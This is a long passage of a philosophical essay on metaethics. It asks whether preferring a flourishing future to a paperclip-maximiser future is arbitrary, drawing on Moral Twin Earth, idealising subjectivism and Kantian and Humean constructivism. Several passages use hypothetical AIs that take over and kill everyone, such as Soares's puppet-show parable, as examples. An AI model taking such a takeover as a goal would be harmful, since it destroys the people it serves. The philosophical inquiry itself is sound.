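The semantic reply can't make anyone start caring about what F contains. Someone who doesn't care might accept that F is good and still ask why anyone should pursue what is good instead of what is p-good. Yudkowsky would say that "should" already brings in a standard, and that by our standard the answer is obvious. That is true, but Clarke-Doane's example of *ought* and *ought-twin* suggests that a person could know everything about both standards and still have to decide which to follow. People who already care about what F contains don't face this decision in practice,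 and the semantic reply shows them that the lack of a universal standard is no reason to stop caring.

### Moral Twin Earth

We can easily accept that we and the Pebblesorters are talking about different things, but it is much harder to accept this about two human beings. Suppose Bob says abortion is wrong and Sally says it isn't. If each is using "wrong" for their own standard, they could both be right, and they wouldn't be disagreeing. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay concluded that what Yudkowsky had analysed wasn't morality.

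Moral Twin Earth, a thought experiment Horgan and Timmons devised as an objection to naturalist realists such as Boyd, raises the same problem. Väyrynen describes it in detail in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. People on Earth call an option "good" when it produces the most happiness overall, while people on Moral Twin Earth call an option "good" when they could will everyone to act in the same way. Suppose that killing one innocent person would save many others. A visitor from Earth says the killing would be good, and a Twin Earther says it would not. Horgan and Timmons think the Twin Earther is clearly denying what the visitor says, which would not be so if "good" worked like "water".

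The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects this with an old problem for relativism. If "wrong" meant "what my community disapproves of", people would contradict themselves whenever they said their community disapproved of something harmless, and they obviously don't. Boyd's theory of reference faces a similar problem. Yudkowsky's account differs in that the speaker's values determine the reference, but that may not protect it. According to Freiman's *Goodness and Moral Twin Earth*, the example also threatens dispositional theories of value, which explain what is valuable by what people would be disposed to value in suitable conditions.

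Jorn Sonderholm argued in 2013 that the intuition is unreliable, and Horgan and Timmons defended it in *Exploring Intuitions on Moral Twin Earth*. Väyrynen thinks Boyd can answer the objection even if we trust our intuitions. For Boyd, a community's word refers to a property only if using the word tends to bring people's beliefs about that property closer to the truth. Suppose the two communities continue to reason well and without bias. If they would eventually call the same things "good", they are very probably already talking about the same property and disagreeing about it. If they would never agree, it is less clear that they mean the same thing.

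The Pebblesorters illustrate both possibilities. Biko's followers and their critics disagreed about a single subject, and further thought settled the disagreement. But humans and Pebblesorters could talk indefinitely without any human coming to feel that a heap of 38 pebbles was wrong. Similarly, a commenter on *Inseparably Right* asked whether an AI that maximises pencils and one that maximises paperclips need disagree about any facts, and it is hard to think of a fact they would have to disagree about.

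This reply works better for a realist than for anyone else. Väyrynen can say that if the communities never agree, at least one of them has failed to keep track of what is good. Without realism, each might just be learning more about its own standard. The reply then has a problem with Ana and Ben, because if no amount of reflection would bring them to the same view of the best experience, it implies that each may be right and that their argument is a misunderstanding. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by saying that our ability to care about morality is a complex product of evolution, so it must be nearly the same in everyone. But the ability to learn a language is also a complex product of evolution, and people speak thousands of languages.

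In *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002), Merli suggests a better way to preserve the disagreement. He would let the two communities' moral words refer to different properties but treat the last "ought" before an action as expressing an attitude, as noncognitivists do. The visitor and the Twin Earther then disagree because one favours the killing and the other opposes it. Väyrynen also notes that philosophers dispute whether two people must refer to the same thing to disagree. On the empty planet, you and Clippy could agree about what is good and what has clippyflurph but still disagree about what to do. That explains why Clippy seems like an opponent and not just a speaker of a foreign language. The drawback is that no fact settles this last disagreement, so Yudkowsky's account would need help from a theory he doesn't hold.

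### A standard with room for aliens

If "good" refers to what humans value, preferring F may seem like favouring our own species. Yudkowsky and Soares answer this charge in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025) by describing what they value. They care about the welfare of minds that run on transistors and minds whose values are nothing like ours. They think humanity should one day build minds that surpass it, and they would hate to see the values of the twenty-first century fixed for ever. With enough safeguards, they might even welcome some aliens who care nothing for variety or sentience, but they would not give such aliens absolute power. They call this a "cosmic paradox of tolerance".

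Soares illustrates the argument with a parable. One engineer doubts that AI will be obsessed with a single goal. Another remarks that a machine that wanted titanium cubes would think *we* were obsessed, since we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilisations and never spare one for cubes. The first engineer then hopes that the AI will at least have complex goals. Its goals do turn out to be complex, but it kills everyone on Earth and every alien child it can reach. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike, but nobody is watching them and the AI itself has never felt anything.

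By the cosmopolitan standard, the puppet shows are as worthless as paperclips, because they contain nobody who could enjoy them. The case against a real AI takeover therefore depends on a prediction about what the AI's successors would be like. If they were conscious and enjoyed their lives, as Barnett thinks they might, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to count that in the successors' favour. Much of their disagreement with Barnett is about this prediction, not about whether non-human minds matter.

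Their argument rebuts the charge of favouring humans as such, but it still favours minds over objects, as the remark about titanium cubes suggests. It also gives humans a large say in what happens to everyone else. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who warn about AI of treating AIs as outsiders and of wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of this criticism unconvincing but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

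In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith separates the fear that AIs will kill people and take what belongs to them from the fear that they will use the future for something worthless. He imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Liberals would leave them alone, as they would a neighbour who collects stamps. Carlsmith thinks that someone who woke up among peaceful alien paperclippers, in a society with no suffering but little happiness, should also mostly leave them alone, even if able to turn their factories into something more fun. Our values therefore have room for Clippy, even though Clippy gives our wishes no weight at all.

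Clippy wouldn't see this as a point in our favour, and Carlsmith doesn't claim that most agents would come to value niceness. But the complaint about partiality comes from people, not Clippy. They think it is unfair to favour one's own side, and Yudkowsky and Soares share that standard. By that standard, you do look partial if you refuse to let Clippy have any of the empty planet, as you do in Carlsmith's example. It would be much harder to call you partial if you had offered to divide the planet and fought only when Clippy refused.

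## Idealised preference: what we would want if we knew and reflected more

The Pebblesorters in Yudkowsky's story gave up heaps of 91 after thinking harder about which heaps were correct. Humans also drop preferences when they learn more, which suggests another way to deny P2. Perhaps a preference isn't arbitrary, even with no stance-independent measure to support it, if the person who has it would keep it after learning the relevant facts and thinking them through.

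A simpler view would take people's preferences as they are. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) objects that if my disapproving of something is enough to make it wrong for me, then all my moral attitudes are correct, however arbitrary. I could never improve morally, and reflection would be pointless, because I would already be as discerning as possible. To avoid this, a subjectivist needs some gap between what people want and what is valuable relative to them.

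### Whose preferences count

In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows every non-moral fact, imagines all of them vividly, has no stake in the outcome, feels no special attachment to anyone, and is consistent. Since the observer is nobody in particular, everyone gets the same answers. But Firth added that the observer is otherwise normal. If that means "like a normal human being", Clippy could ask why it should listen to this observer rather than one that is otherwise a normal paperclip maximiser.

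Peter Railton instead idealises the person whose good is in question. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, traces the steps that lead to this theory, starting from the view that something is good for me if I want it. This fails if I want a strong drug without knowing its long-term effects. So we ask what I would want if I knew all about my options and had experienced the lives I could lead. But my informed self may have tastes I lack. If I am a labourer who never learned mathematics, and he loves proving theorems, his wish to work on a hard problem is a poor guide to what is good for me. Railton therefore treats the informed self as an adviser. My good is what he would want me to want, given my actual situation. He may want expensive wine for himself, but he wouldn't want me to want it if I couldn't taste the difference.

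David Lewis (1989) asked which things we would value if we imagined them as fully as possible, where valuing something means wanting to want it. "We" can mean a small group of similar people or all of humanity, and Lewis left open whether everyone would value the same things. Michael Smith (1994) thought that what I have reason to do depends on what I would want myself to do if I were fully rational, and that all fully rational agents would agree about this. If he is right, Clippy can't be fully rational while it is devoted to paperclips.

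In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition as a goal for a powerful AI. The proposal idealises the preferences of humanity as a whole. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more like the people they wished they were. It would act where those wishes agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

### "If and only if, and because"

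Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* defines idealising subjectivism as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to an agent if and only if, *and because*, the agent would have certain attitudes towards it after some process of idealisation. The attitudes could be desires, judgements, commitments or plans. Unlike Railton's theory, which is about a person's own welfare, this definition covers anything the person might value, including futures in which they no longer exist.

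A moral realist could accept the definition if it left out the words "and because". Suppose F, the flourishing future, is better than P, the paperclip future, whatever anyone thinks, and that all fully informed agents prefer F because they have learned that it is better. F would then be better exactly when idealised agents preferred it, but their preference would only detect its value. An idealising subjectivist thinks the preference *makes* F better. This view would still be subjectivist even if all idealised agents agreed, as long as the value came from their attitudes. It is therefore compatible with P1, the claim that no stance-independent measure ranks futures.

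Several of Carlsmith's cases show what idealising is supposed to correct. Alfred wants his puppy, Doggo, to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way. Betty is passionate about a cause, but would reject her feelings if she realised that they came from wanting to impress a friend. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York, and keeps paying to swap one holiday for another. If she noticed that she could keep losing money this way for ever, she would settle on a consistent order.

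Preferences about futures can rest on the same mistakes. Someone might welcome a universe of machines because she pictures them enjoying themselves. If the machines would feel nothing, she is making Alfred's mistake on a much larger scale. But it is hard to think of a fact about paperclips that would make most people want a universe full of them. If we would still prefer F after correcting our mistakes, P is bad relative to us. Clippy would still prefer P, since it is well informed and has already reflected, so P is good relative to Clippy.

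Yudkowsky can call Clippy's devotion to paperclips arbitrary, but an idealising subjectivist can't, at least not in the sense that matters for P2. Idealising subjectivism must also allow for agents who coherently want to maximise suffering, or who don't care about their own future agony. The ideally coherent Caligula is a well-known example. Carlsmith thinks the view immediately implies such cases. People who find them intolerable probably want more from a theory of value than any subjectivist can offer.

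### Why idealise?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch argues that subjectivists have trouble explaining why the preferences of someone calm and well informed should count for more than those of someone tired and ignorant. We replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows, so a failing battery can make the watch wrong. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch couldn't be wrong, and we would lose that reason for replacing the battery. Subjectivists are in a similar position because they think there is no independent truth about value for our preferences to match.

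Enoch thinks subjectivists face a dilemma. They want value to be connected to the person whose value it is, which favours her actual desires, but a theory based on those gives absurd results. Idealised desires give more believable results, but if that is the only reason for choosing them, subjectivists seem to be adjusting the theory to produce answers they already accept.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on a mistake isn't really for the thing as it is. For example, a woman might long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She wants the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would get. Sobel compares idealising to a careful ice cream tasting, in which people cleanse their palates between flavours and try them in different orders. These precautions give each taster an accurate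 impression of the flavours, without anyone needing to know in advance which one they should prefer. Idealising likewise aims to get an independent fact right, but that fact is about what each option is like, not its value.

Enoch replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, but he had already conceded in his original paper that his argument does little to undermine theorists who admit they are revising our ordinary idea of value. Sobel says that defenders of idealisation, including Lewis and Railton, have usually presented their views as revisions of this kind.

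Sobel's reply seems right about Alfred, whose desire depends on a false belief about Doggo. It applies less clearly to Francene, who may know exactly what each city is like, or to Betty, who may be well informed about her cause. Carlsmith notes that Alfred's is basically the only one of his eight cases in which someone misjudges how to get what they want. If subjectivists also require the ideal self to be coherent, calm or empathetic, they need another reason for doing so. Still, accurate information is the correction that matters most for comparing F with P, because if people know whether anyone in P is conscious and what life in F is like, it is hard to object that they want something they have only imagined.

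### Taking in every possible life

In a 1994 paper, Sobel himself criticised theories that demand *full* information, arguing that nobody could have an accurate impression of every life they might lead. One of his examples is a first kiss. An adviser who had to know what all my possible first kisses would be like could experience only one of them, because after that she would already have kissed someone.

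The essayist Gwern's LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument, which considers two kinds of adviser. A serial adviser lives one life after another and remembers them all, so her earlier lives affect how she experiences the later ones. An adviser with amnesia forgets each life before starting the next. She can experience a first kiss as a first in every life, but she may judge the same life differently at different times, and we then need a way to decide which judgement counts.

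Connie Rosati raised a related problem in 1995. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) describes an adviser who must compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness. Only a certain sort of person can fully appreciate either life, and an adviser who could be both sorts would have no personality of her own that could prefer one life to the other. Rosati also doubts that we would care what such an adviser wanted. For example, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of himself is obsessed with it.

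Norlin thinks these arguments count only against theories on which the adviser knows everything about the options. If she instead knows everything the person is *capable* of knowing, Rosati might accept the theory. Gwern rejects a different assumption, that the adviser must be infallible. Ordinary people compare lives with imperfect knowledge, and an ideal adviser could do it much better and still make mistakes. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* adds that a theory of a person's good can leave some lives unranked, just as we can keep using the word "bald" even though it has borderline cases.

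These replies are enough for comparing F with P. If Clippy's machinery isn't conscious, P contains no lives for the adviser to experience, and she doesn't need to know every life in F to see that many of them are good. The objection is more serious when she compares F with B, the universe of hedonium. She would have to find out what hedonium feels like, and the experience might change her. Carlsmith imagines machines that produce such bliss that regular users come to think time in them is the highest good. These people may have discovered how good the experience is, or they may have become addicted. We couldn't tell which from what they say, because they would claim to have made a discovery in either case.

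### Galaxy Joe

Full information may also require a very unusual mind. Carlsmith suspects that a version of himself who knew everything would be more like a god than a well-read human, and he imagines this version as "galaxy Joe", who has a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which complicated patterns of light bounce between tiny, mirror-like machines. The world's appeal depends on concepts that no human brain can hold, but galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness and compares it to abstract jazz. When Carlsmith asks whether any of it is conscious, galaxy Joe says the closest short answer is no.

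Suppose Carlsmith can create either this world or one where happy puppies play in the grass. Galaxy Joe warns him that choosing the puppies would be an enormous mistake. By stipulation, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. But he can't tell whether that process would show him something precious or turn him into the equivalent of a paperclip maximiser.

A universe of mirrors that feel nothing sounds a lot like P. If galaxy Joe's preferences determine what is valuable relative to Carlsmith, then something much like a paperclip future could be the best future by Carlsmith's own standard. The thought experiment gives no reason to think this would happen. But an idealising subjectivist can't rule it out by pointing out how much Carlsmith dislikes the idea now, since on that theory his present attitudes may be mistaken.

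One response is to require that the adviser's recommendations make sense to the person receiving them. Shemmer imagines an informed self who has converted to a religion. The facts allowed the conversion but didn't require it, so it would be unreasonable for his actual self to convert just because his informed self wants him to. Shemmer suggests that an adviser may give only advice that the actual person could in principle reasonably accept. The person needn't understand the justification, as long as somebody he has good reason to trust could. For galaxy Joe, the question becomes whether Carlsmith has good reason to trust anyone who understands the mirrors. Shemmer also argues that Railton's theory, interpreted to meet such conditions, no longer fits our ordinary idea of well-being.

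Carlsmith also gives an example that doesn't involve enormous brains, in which a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists although it contains no falsehoods or logical errors. If an altruist learns that it would do the same to her, should her ideal self have read it? Excluding influences that would work whatever their content, such as a hypnotic pattern that could convince people of anything, wouldn't exclude the novel, which works because of what it contains. It might also exclude the influences that make people love their home towns, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, yet few would call this brainwashing.

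### Who decides what counts as ideal

Carlsmith assumes that people's desires, beliefs and habits of thought are tangled together, with no separate place where their values are written. These problems wouldn't arise if people were built like the simplest version of Clippy, whose makers wrote "maximize paperclips" in one part of its program. We could make Clippy as clever as we liked and check that the instruction was still there. For people, idealisation is supposed to turn the tangle into definite values. On this theory, the procedure determines what a person's real values are, so preserving those values can't be a condition of a good procedure. Something else has to distinguish idealising a person from changing them arbitrarily, for example by hitting them on the head until they like paperclips.

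Perhaps the right procedure doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Full information is the best candidate, because someone who knew everything could learn nothing more from the world. But subjectivists usually agree with David Hume that facts alone can't determine what we should want for its own sake. If so, knowing all the facts won't settle which of her preferences Francene should give up. The order in which people learn things could also affect which preferences they end up with, even if they all learn everything eventually. The procedure must also specify how much weight to give to simple principles when they conflict with intuitions about particular cases. Carlsmith considers the suggestion of using whatever balance works in science and mathematics, where we can check the answers. But if simplicity helps in science, it does so because the truth is often simple, and that reason doesn't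 apply where there is no independent truth.

We could instead use the procedure the person actually favours. Yudkowsky's proposal does this in part, since it appeals to the people we wish we were. This seems more in the spirit of subjectivism, but people may be as confused about procedures as about everything else. A group that can't agree on which voting system is best can't settle the question by voting with the best system. It is also unclear why wishes about oneself should take priority over other wishes. Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most of us hope the second desire wins, but it is still only a desire, like the first. And if a person's present choice of procedure is final, she can't be wrong about it. Someone who wanted to stop learning at an early age and keep his illusions would then have those illusions built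 into his ideal values.

We can't rule out a procedure for idealising someone's preferences by saying that he wouldn't choose it if he were wiser, because we would first need to know which procedure would make him wiser. Nor is it enough that people would approve of a procedure after going through it. If I brainwashed you into wanting only paperclips, I could probably also make you grateful for it. Requiring more checking raises the question of how much. If we say that your values are what ten copies of you would want after a thousand years' thought, Carlsmith immediately wonders why it isn't a hundred copies, or a billion years.

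A commenter on *On the limits of idealized values* suggests idealising in small steps, each approved by the person we are when we take it. We might start by removing the threat of war, then let our safer, better-rested selves decide what comes next. This would be a sensible plan for a civilisation, but as the commenter admits, even the early steps involve value judgements, because different steps could shift the balance between a person's conflicting desires.

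An idealising subjectivist may not need a single correct procedure. Suppose we find a hundred procedures acceptable for Ana. All hundred resulting versions of Ana prefer F to P, but sixty prefer F to B and forty prefer B. We can say that F is better than P relative to Ana, and that there is no fact about whether F is better than B. In Carlsmith's own example, hardly any of his possible ideal selves would want to spend their resources on eating bricks, so doing that really would be a mistake for him, even if these selves disagree about much else.

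This seems a reasonable answer to P2. The preference for F over P only needs to be stable under the corrections we have reason to accept. If one of the hundred versions of Ana turned into something like galaxy Joe and preferred unconscious mirrors, we would have to use our present values to decide whether that procedure was acceptable after all.

### Choosing among ideal selves

In *Too many cooks*, Horne (2022) makes this use of present values part of the theory. He expects each of us to have many ideal selves, all coherent and fully informed, who disagree about what we should do. Greenie, for example, cares about the environment, her health, her friends and much else. One of her ideal selves is a marine biologist, another is a banker who invests in green technology, and a third blows up coal-fired power stations.

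The ideal selves might vote. Horne is fairly confident that someone could design a voting system that nearly always gave a result, but Greenie could never work out the result. Even if she could, the selves who voted for the winning option might have had incompatible reasons, and it is hard to see why the result should motivate her. He proposes instead that she should do what one ideal self would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to become if she could see them all. Her actual self makes the choice, and the chosen self then acts as a trustee for her interests.

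Horne leaves the final choice to Greenie as she is now, which may seem strange because idealisation was meant to correct her ignorance and confusion. He answers that the candidates are already free of these faults: every option is one that a fully informed and coherent version of her would endorse, so the choice among them is up to her. He thinks people do something similar when they turn down a powerful job because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in it.

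This explains how someone could reject galaxy Joe without making a mistake. But the proposal works only if there is a fact about which self Greenie would choose. Carlsmith worries that such choices could depend on the weather, or on what someone had for breakfast. If Greenie would choose the biologist on a sunny morning and the bomber after a bad night, we still don't know what she has reason to do. She also can't reliably judge candidates whose minds she can't understand, and may pick whichever seems familiar.

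Carlsmith doubts that people should look for an ideal self to obey. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every idealisation procedure led to it. If the friend would become a villain under certain conditions, that is one more fact for him to respond to. On this view, people partly create their values by choosing, and the selves they might become are only advisers.

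A defender of P2 might say that a choice that isn't governed by any standard is arbitrary. Carlsmith admits that he has no complete reply, but points out that people aren't indifferent when they make choices like this. Unlike the shopper with the tins of soup, the friend who rejects Voldemort has a reason for his choice. He cares about the people Voldemort would hurt.

### Would humans become paperclippers to one another?

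Coherent extrapolated volition would act on humanity's idealised wishes only where they agreed, so how much it could do depends on how much those wishes overlap. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith asks whether people who reflected and then had unlimited power would want such different things that each would be as bad as a paperclip maximiser by the others' values.

He quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to the train lines around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, all the lines follow the same route, so it doesn't matter which you take. After West Oakland, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, on opposite sides of the map. Moral theories similarly agree that we shouldn't steal from the poor, because people designed them to fit the same familiar cases. Alexander suggests that, taken to extremes, utilitarianism might fill the universe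 with rats on heroin, while a religious morality might have everyone singing hymns in giant cubes of semiprecious stone.

Soares expects the first powerful AIs to be a mess of interconnected mechanisms with no clear goal, so what they end up wanting will depend on exactly how they resolve their internal conflicts. Carlsmith asks why the same wouldn't be true of humans. We share bodies, genes and ways of growing up, and that may be enough for us to end up wanting similar things. But he thinks this is a convenient hypothesis about human psychology that nobody has yet defended properly.

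Selfishness could divide people even if they agreed about every abstract question. Suppose Bob and Sally are complete egoists. If Sally gets the whole universe and Bob has no place in it, her future is worth no more to him than Clippy's. Most people are less selfish than this, but they do favour their own families and communities. They might need only a small part of the universe to provide for them, and be willing to use the rest for more impartial aims. Carlsmith replies that this is another convenient hypothesis, and that if limited wants solve the problem for humans, perhaps we could give AIs limited wants too.

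Carlsmith says that some of Yudkowsky's assumptions lead toward such thorough mistrust between people, but he doesn't hold that view himself or attribute it to Yudkowsky. He thinks a great many humans would create something much better than paperclips. So people could disagree about the best future and still agree about paperclips, as Ana and Ben do.

Carlsmith thinks much of the alarm comes from imagining that one agent will rearrange the universe to suit itself. People have never all had the same values, and they live together partly because laws, incentives and limits on power keep any one of them from deciding everything. A commenter on his essay argues that if sharing the world with powerful agents whose values differ from ours were always bad for us, ordinary population growth would be bad for everyone already alive, which seems false. Carlsmith agrees that the balance of power matters,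 but he doesn't think it is enough. Machines that wanted staples, paperclips and thumbtacks could divide the galaxies fairly and trade forever, and none of those galaxies would contain anything Bob or Sally wanted.

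## Constructivism: value from the standpoint of an agent

Constructivists, like idealising subjectivists, deny P2, the premise that a preference is arbitrary unless a stance-independent measure supports it. Idealising subjectivists try to predict what people would want after learning and reflecting, and they have trouble saying which kind of reflection counts. Constructivists instead start with what people already value and ask what follows from it. Suppose a woman wants her garden to feed her family through the winter and knows that slugs are eating the cabbages. She has a reason to do something about the slugs. We can establish this without working out what she would want after long reflection or finding a fact that would matter to every possible mind. If she denies that she has a reason to act, she is mistaken by her own standard.

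Street's evolutionary argument against realism leads her to this view, and Guardo quotes her general definition of it in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*. A fact is a reason for someone to act if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of that person's other judgements about reasons. The fact is a reason because the judgement withstands this scrutiny, not because the judgement detects a reason that already existed. In *What is Constructivism in Ethics and Metaethics?* (2010), Street argues that this idea of a practical standpoint describes constructivism better than the usual definition in terms of a procedure.

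A preference for F, the flourishing future, over P, the paperclip future, can therefore be correct or mistaken for a particular person even if no stance-independent measure ranks the two. Constructivists disagree about how much every valuer is committed to valuing. Kantian constructivists, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that anyone who values anything must value the capacity to act for reasons, both in themselves and in others. If they are right, even Clippy must value that capacity. Humean constructivists, such as Street, think a person's reasons depend on the values that person happens to start with.

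### From wanting something to valuing humanity

Korsgaard's best-known argument comes from Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures she gave in 1992. It has roughly six steps.

1. People can step back from a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Korsgaard thinks that other animals can't do this, and simply act on the desires they have.
2. Someone who has stepped back can't go on until she takes something to be a reason. In Korsgaard's words, "the reflective mind cannot settle for perception and desire".
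3. She decides what counts as a reason by applying a principle, and the principle expresses how she thinks of herself. Korsgaard calls this her practical identity, meaning a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. A psychiatrist, for example, keeps her patients' secrets because that is part of being a psychiatrist.
4. She could give up most of her identities, but she couldn't do without any, because she would then have no reasons and couldn't act. This need comes from her being a reflective agent, which Korsgaard, following Kant, calls her humanity.
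5. So whenever she treats one of her identities as a source of reasons, she is already valuing her own humanity.
6. Reasons are not private, so she must value humanity in other people too.

"Humanity" here is a capacity, not a species, and a machine could have it.

Korsgaard recognises that the first three steps are compatible with almost any way of life. Someone who thinks of herself as the slave of her passions will act on whatever she wants at the moment, and one who thinks of herself as the steward of her own interests will be an egoist. Only someone who thinks of herself as a member of a community of all rational beings will follow the moral law, so morality has to come from the last three steps.

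Clippy might not even reach the first. If it acts on its desire for paperclips without asking whether the desire is a reason, it is like Korsgaard's animals, and the argument doesn't apply to it. A Clippy that does ask will presumably answer that the reason to bend wire is that there will be more paperclips. Korsgaard tests such answers by asking whether the agent could will the underlying principle as a law. Clippy easily could, since there would be many more paperclips if everyone turned whatever they found into paperclips.

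The argument then has to show that Clippy values its own agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), critics object that whatever makes value possible need not be valuable itself. For example, a listener needs oxygen to enjoy a concert but needn't value oxygen for its own sake. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) replies that she doesn't need the general principle they attack. She says that valuing a person means treating what matters to that person as worth pursuing, so you show that you value yourself when you pursue something only because it matters to you.

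Clippy could answer that it pursues paperclips because they are paperclips, not because they matter to Clippy, and that it would melt itself down if that produced one more in total. Many people could say something similar. A father who pulls his daughter out of a river does it for her sake, not because her life is one of his interests. Korsgaard would ask what makes the daughter's life, or a paperclip, worth pursuing if no stance-independent fact does, and she thinks the value has to come from the valuer. But Clippy could accept this explanation of why paperclips have value without caring what happens to the valuer.

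Even if Clippy values its own agency, the argument still has to show why it should value yours, and this seems the weakest step. An egoist can say that each person's interests give reasons only to that person. Korsgaard thinks this wrongly treats reasons as private possessions. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that there couldn't be a language only one person could possibly understand, and Korsgaard thinks reasons are public in much the same way. If you are tormenting a stranger and he calls on you to stop, you can't hear his words as mere noise, and she thinks you also can't help hearing them as giving you a reason to stop.

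But people can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player can see why her opponent should take her queen, and this gives her no reason to leave it undefended. A defender of Korsgaard might reply that the two players have agreed to compete, and that they share deeper reasons to play fairly and give each other time to think. That is true of chess, but you and Clippy have no such agreement on the empty planet. Clippy would understand your reasons well, because it would need to predict how you might try to stop it. The comparison with language shows that Clippy could understand your reasons, but Korsgaard's argument works only if they also count as reasons for Clippy.

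The philosopher Onora O'Neill tries to reach a similar conclusion without relying on an ideal of rational agency. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she starts with finite beings who depend on one another and have no instinct or law to coordinate them in advance. They can reason together only on principles that all of them could follow, and they couldn't all follow a principle that destroys or undermines the agency of some of them. She concludes that they must not harm, coerce or deceive one another. This is a plausible account of why human beings need shared principles, but it would stop applying to Clippy once Clippy had enough factories to do without other agents.

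### Agents and shmagents

Constructivism also faces a more general dilemma. If nothing constrains what people construct, the results are arbitrary. If something does, there seems to be at least one standard that nobody constructed, and realists were right about that standard. Korsgaard answers that the constraints come from the activity itself. A house has to keep the weather out, and this standard doesn't need to be imposed from outside, because giving shelter is what makes something a house. Similarly, she thinks, governing oneself by principles one could will as laws is what makes someone an agent. A person who acts badly is still trying to do this but does it poorly, just as a leaking house still gives shelter, but poorly.

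In 2006 Enoch asked why anyone should care about meeting such a standard. Someone might accept everything Korsgaard says about agents and still be happy to be a "shmagent", a being much like an agent but without what agency requires. Similarly, if we tell a chess player that moving a rook diagonally isn't chess, he has a reason to stop only if he has a reason to play chess rather than another game.

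The usual reply is that people can't give up agency as they can give up chess, because anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating, and so is already an agent. Enoch can grant this, because being unable to give up agency doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to follow its rules. Similarly, a prisoner doesn't have a reason to follow the prison's rules just because he can't escape.

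Other philosophers deny that agents need a reason to be agents. Paakkunainen, in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons to act even if they have no reason to be agents. Similarly, a man who had no reason to become a father can still have a reason to feed his son. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, thinks the objection seems stronger than it is because philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's standard gets its authority.

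These replies are reasonable, partly because a realist faces a similar question. Clarke-Doane's *ought-twin* argument shows that we could know the normative truths Enoch believes in and still have to decide whether to follow them. So if Korsgaard's view fails because we can always ask for one more reason, Enoch's view fails too.

Clippy presents a different problem, which the replies don't solve. We can use "agent" in a thin sense, for any being that pursues ends and takes the means to them, or in a thick sense that includes respect for others. Clippy is certainly an agent in the thin sense, but such an agent needn't care about anyone else. If we insist on the thick sense, Clippy isn't an agent, but that classification doesn't hinder its pursuit of paperclips.

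Even if Korsgaard's argument worked on Clippy, it wouldn't obviously rank F above P. Clippy would have to respect existing people as ends in themselves, and perhaps other animals too, since Korsgaard now thinks Kant's principle extends to all sentient beings. This would rule out the usual route to P, in which Clippy kills everyone. But respecting the people who exist doesn't require wanting there to be more of them. On the empty planet, Clippy would have only you to respect. It would owe you fair treatment, but nothing in the argument would make a utopia there better than a heap of paperclips.

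### The man who didn't care about Tuesdays

Street rejects both realism and the Kantian argument, and concludes that an agent's reasons must depend on the values the agent happens to start with. She does think valuing involves some rules. If the woman with the garden knows that her plan depends on dealing with the slugs, and yet sees no reason at all to do it, we should doubt that she really wants the cabbages. But these rules govern how a person's values fit together, and don't give anyone a first thing to care about.

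Derek Parfit's example of a man with future Tuesday indifference seems to show that this account leaves something out. The man doesn't care about pain he will feel on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, although he knows all the relevant facts and his preferences are consistent. Parfit calls him irrational because the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. If Parfit is right, a consistent set of values can be mistaken, and perhaps Clippy's is.

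Street defended the man in a 2009 paper. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (Chappell 2009) describes the two versions of him that Street imagines. In one, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he cheerfully books an agonising operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he wakes up horrified and tries to cancel it. His earlier self is plotting against his Tuesday self, almost as if two people were taking turns in one body. This makes the case hard to judge, because inflicting suffering on an unwilling Tuesday self may be morally objectionable as well as irrational.

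In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, doesn't care about the pain even while he is feeling it. Because of some strange evolutionary history, every Tuesday he becomes as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals, and it doesn't distress him. When we picture this in detail, his willingness to have painful operations on Tuesdays no longer seems so odd.

Chappell objects that Indy's preference isn't about Tuesdays as such. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that pain had stopped bothering him and infer that it was Tuesday. Like anyone, he prefers to have pains when they won't make him suffer. A proper test needs a man who would suffer just as much on any day but who cares about the date itself.

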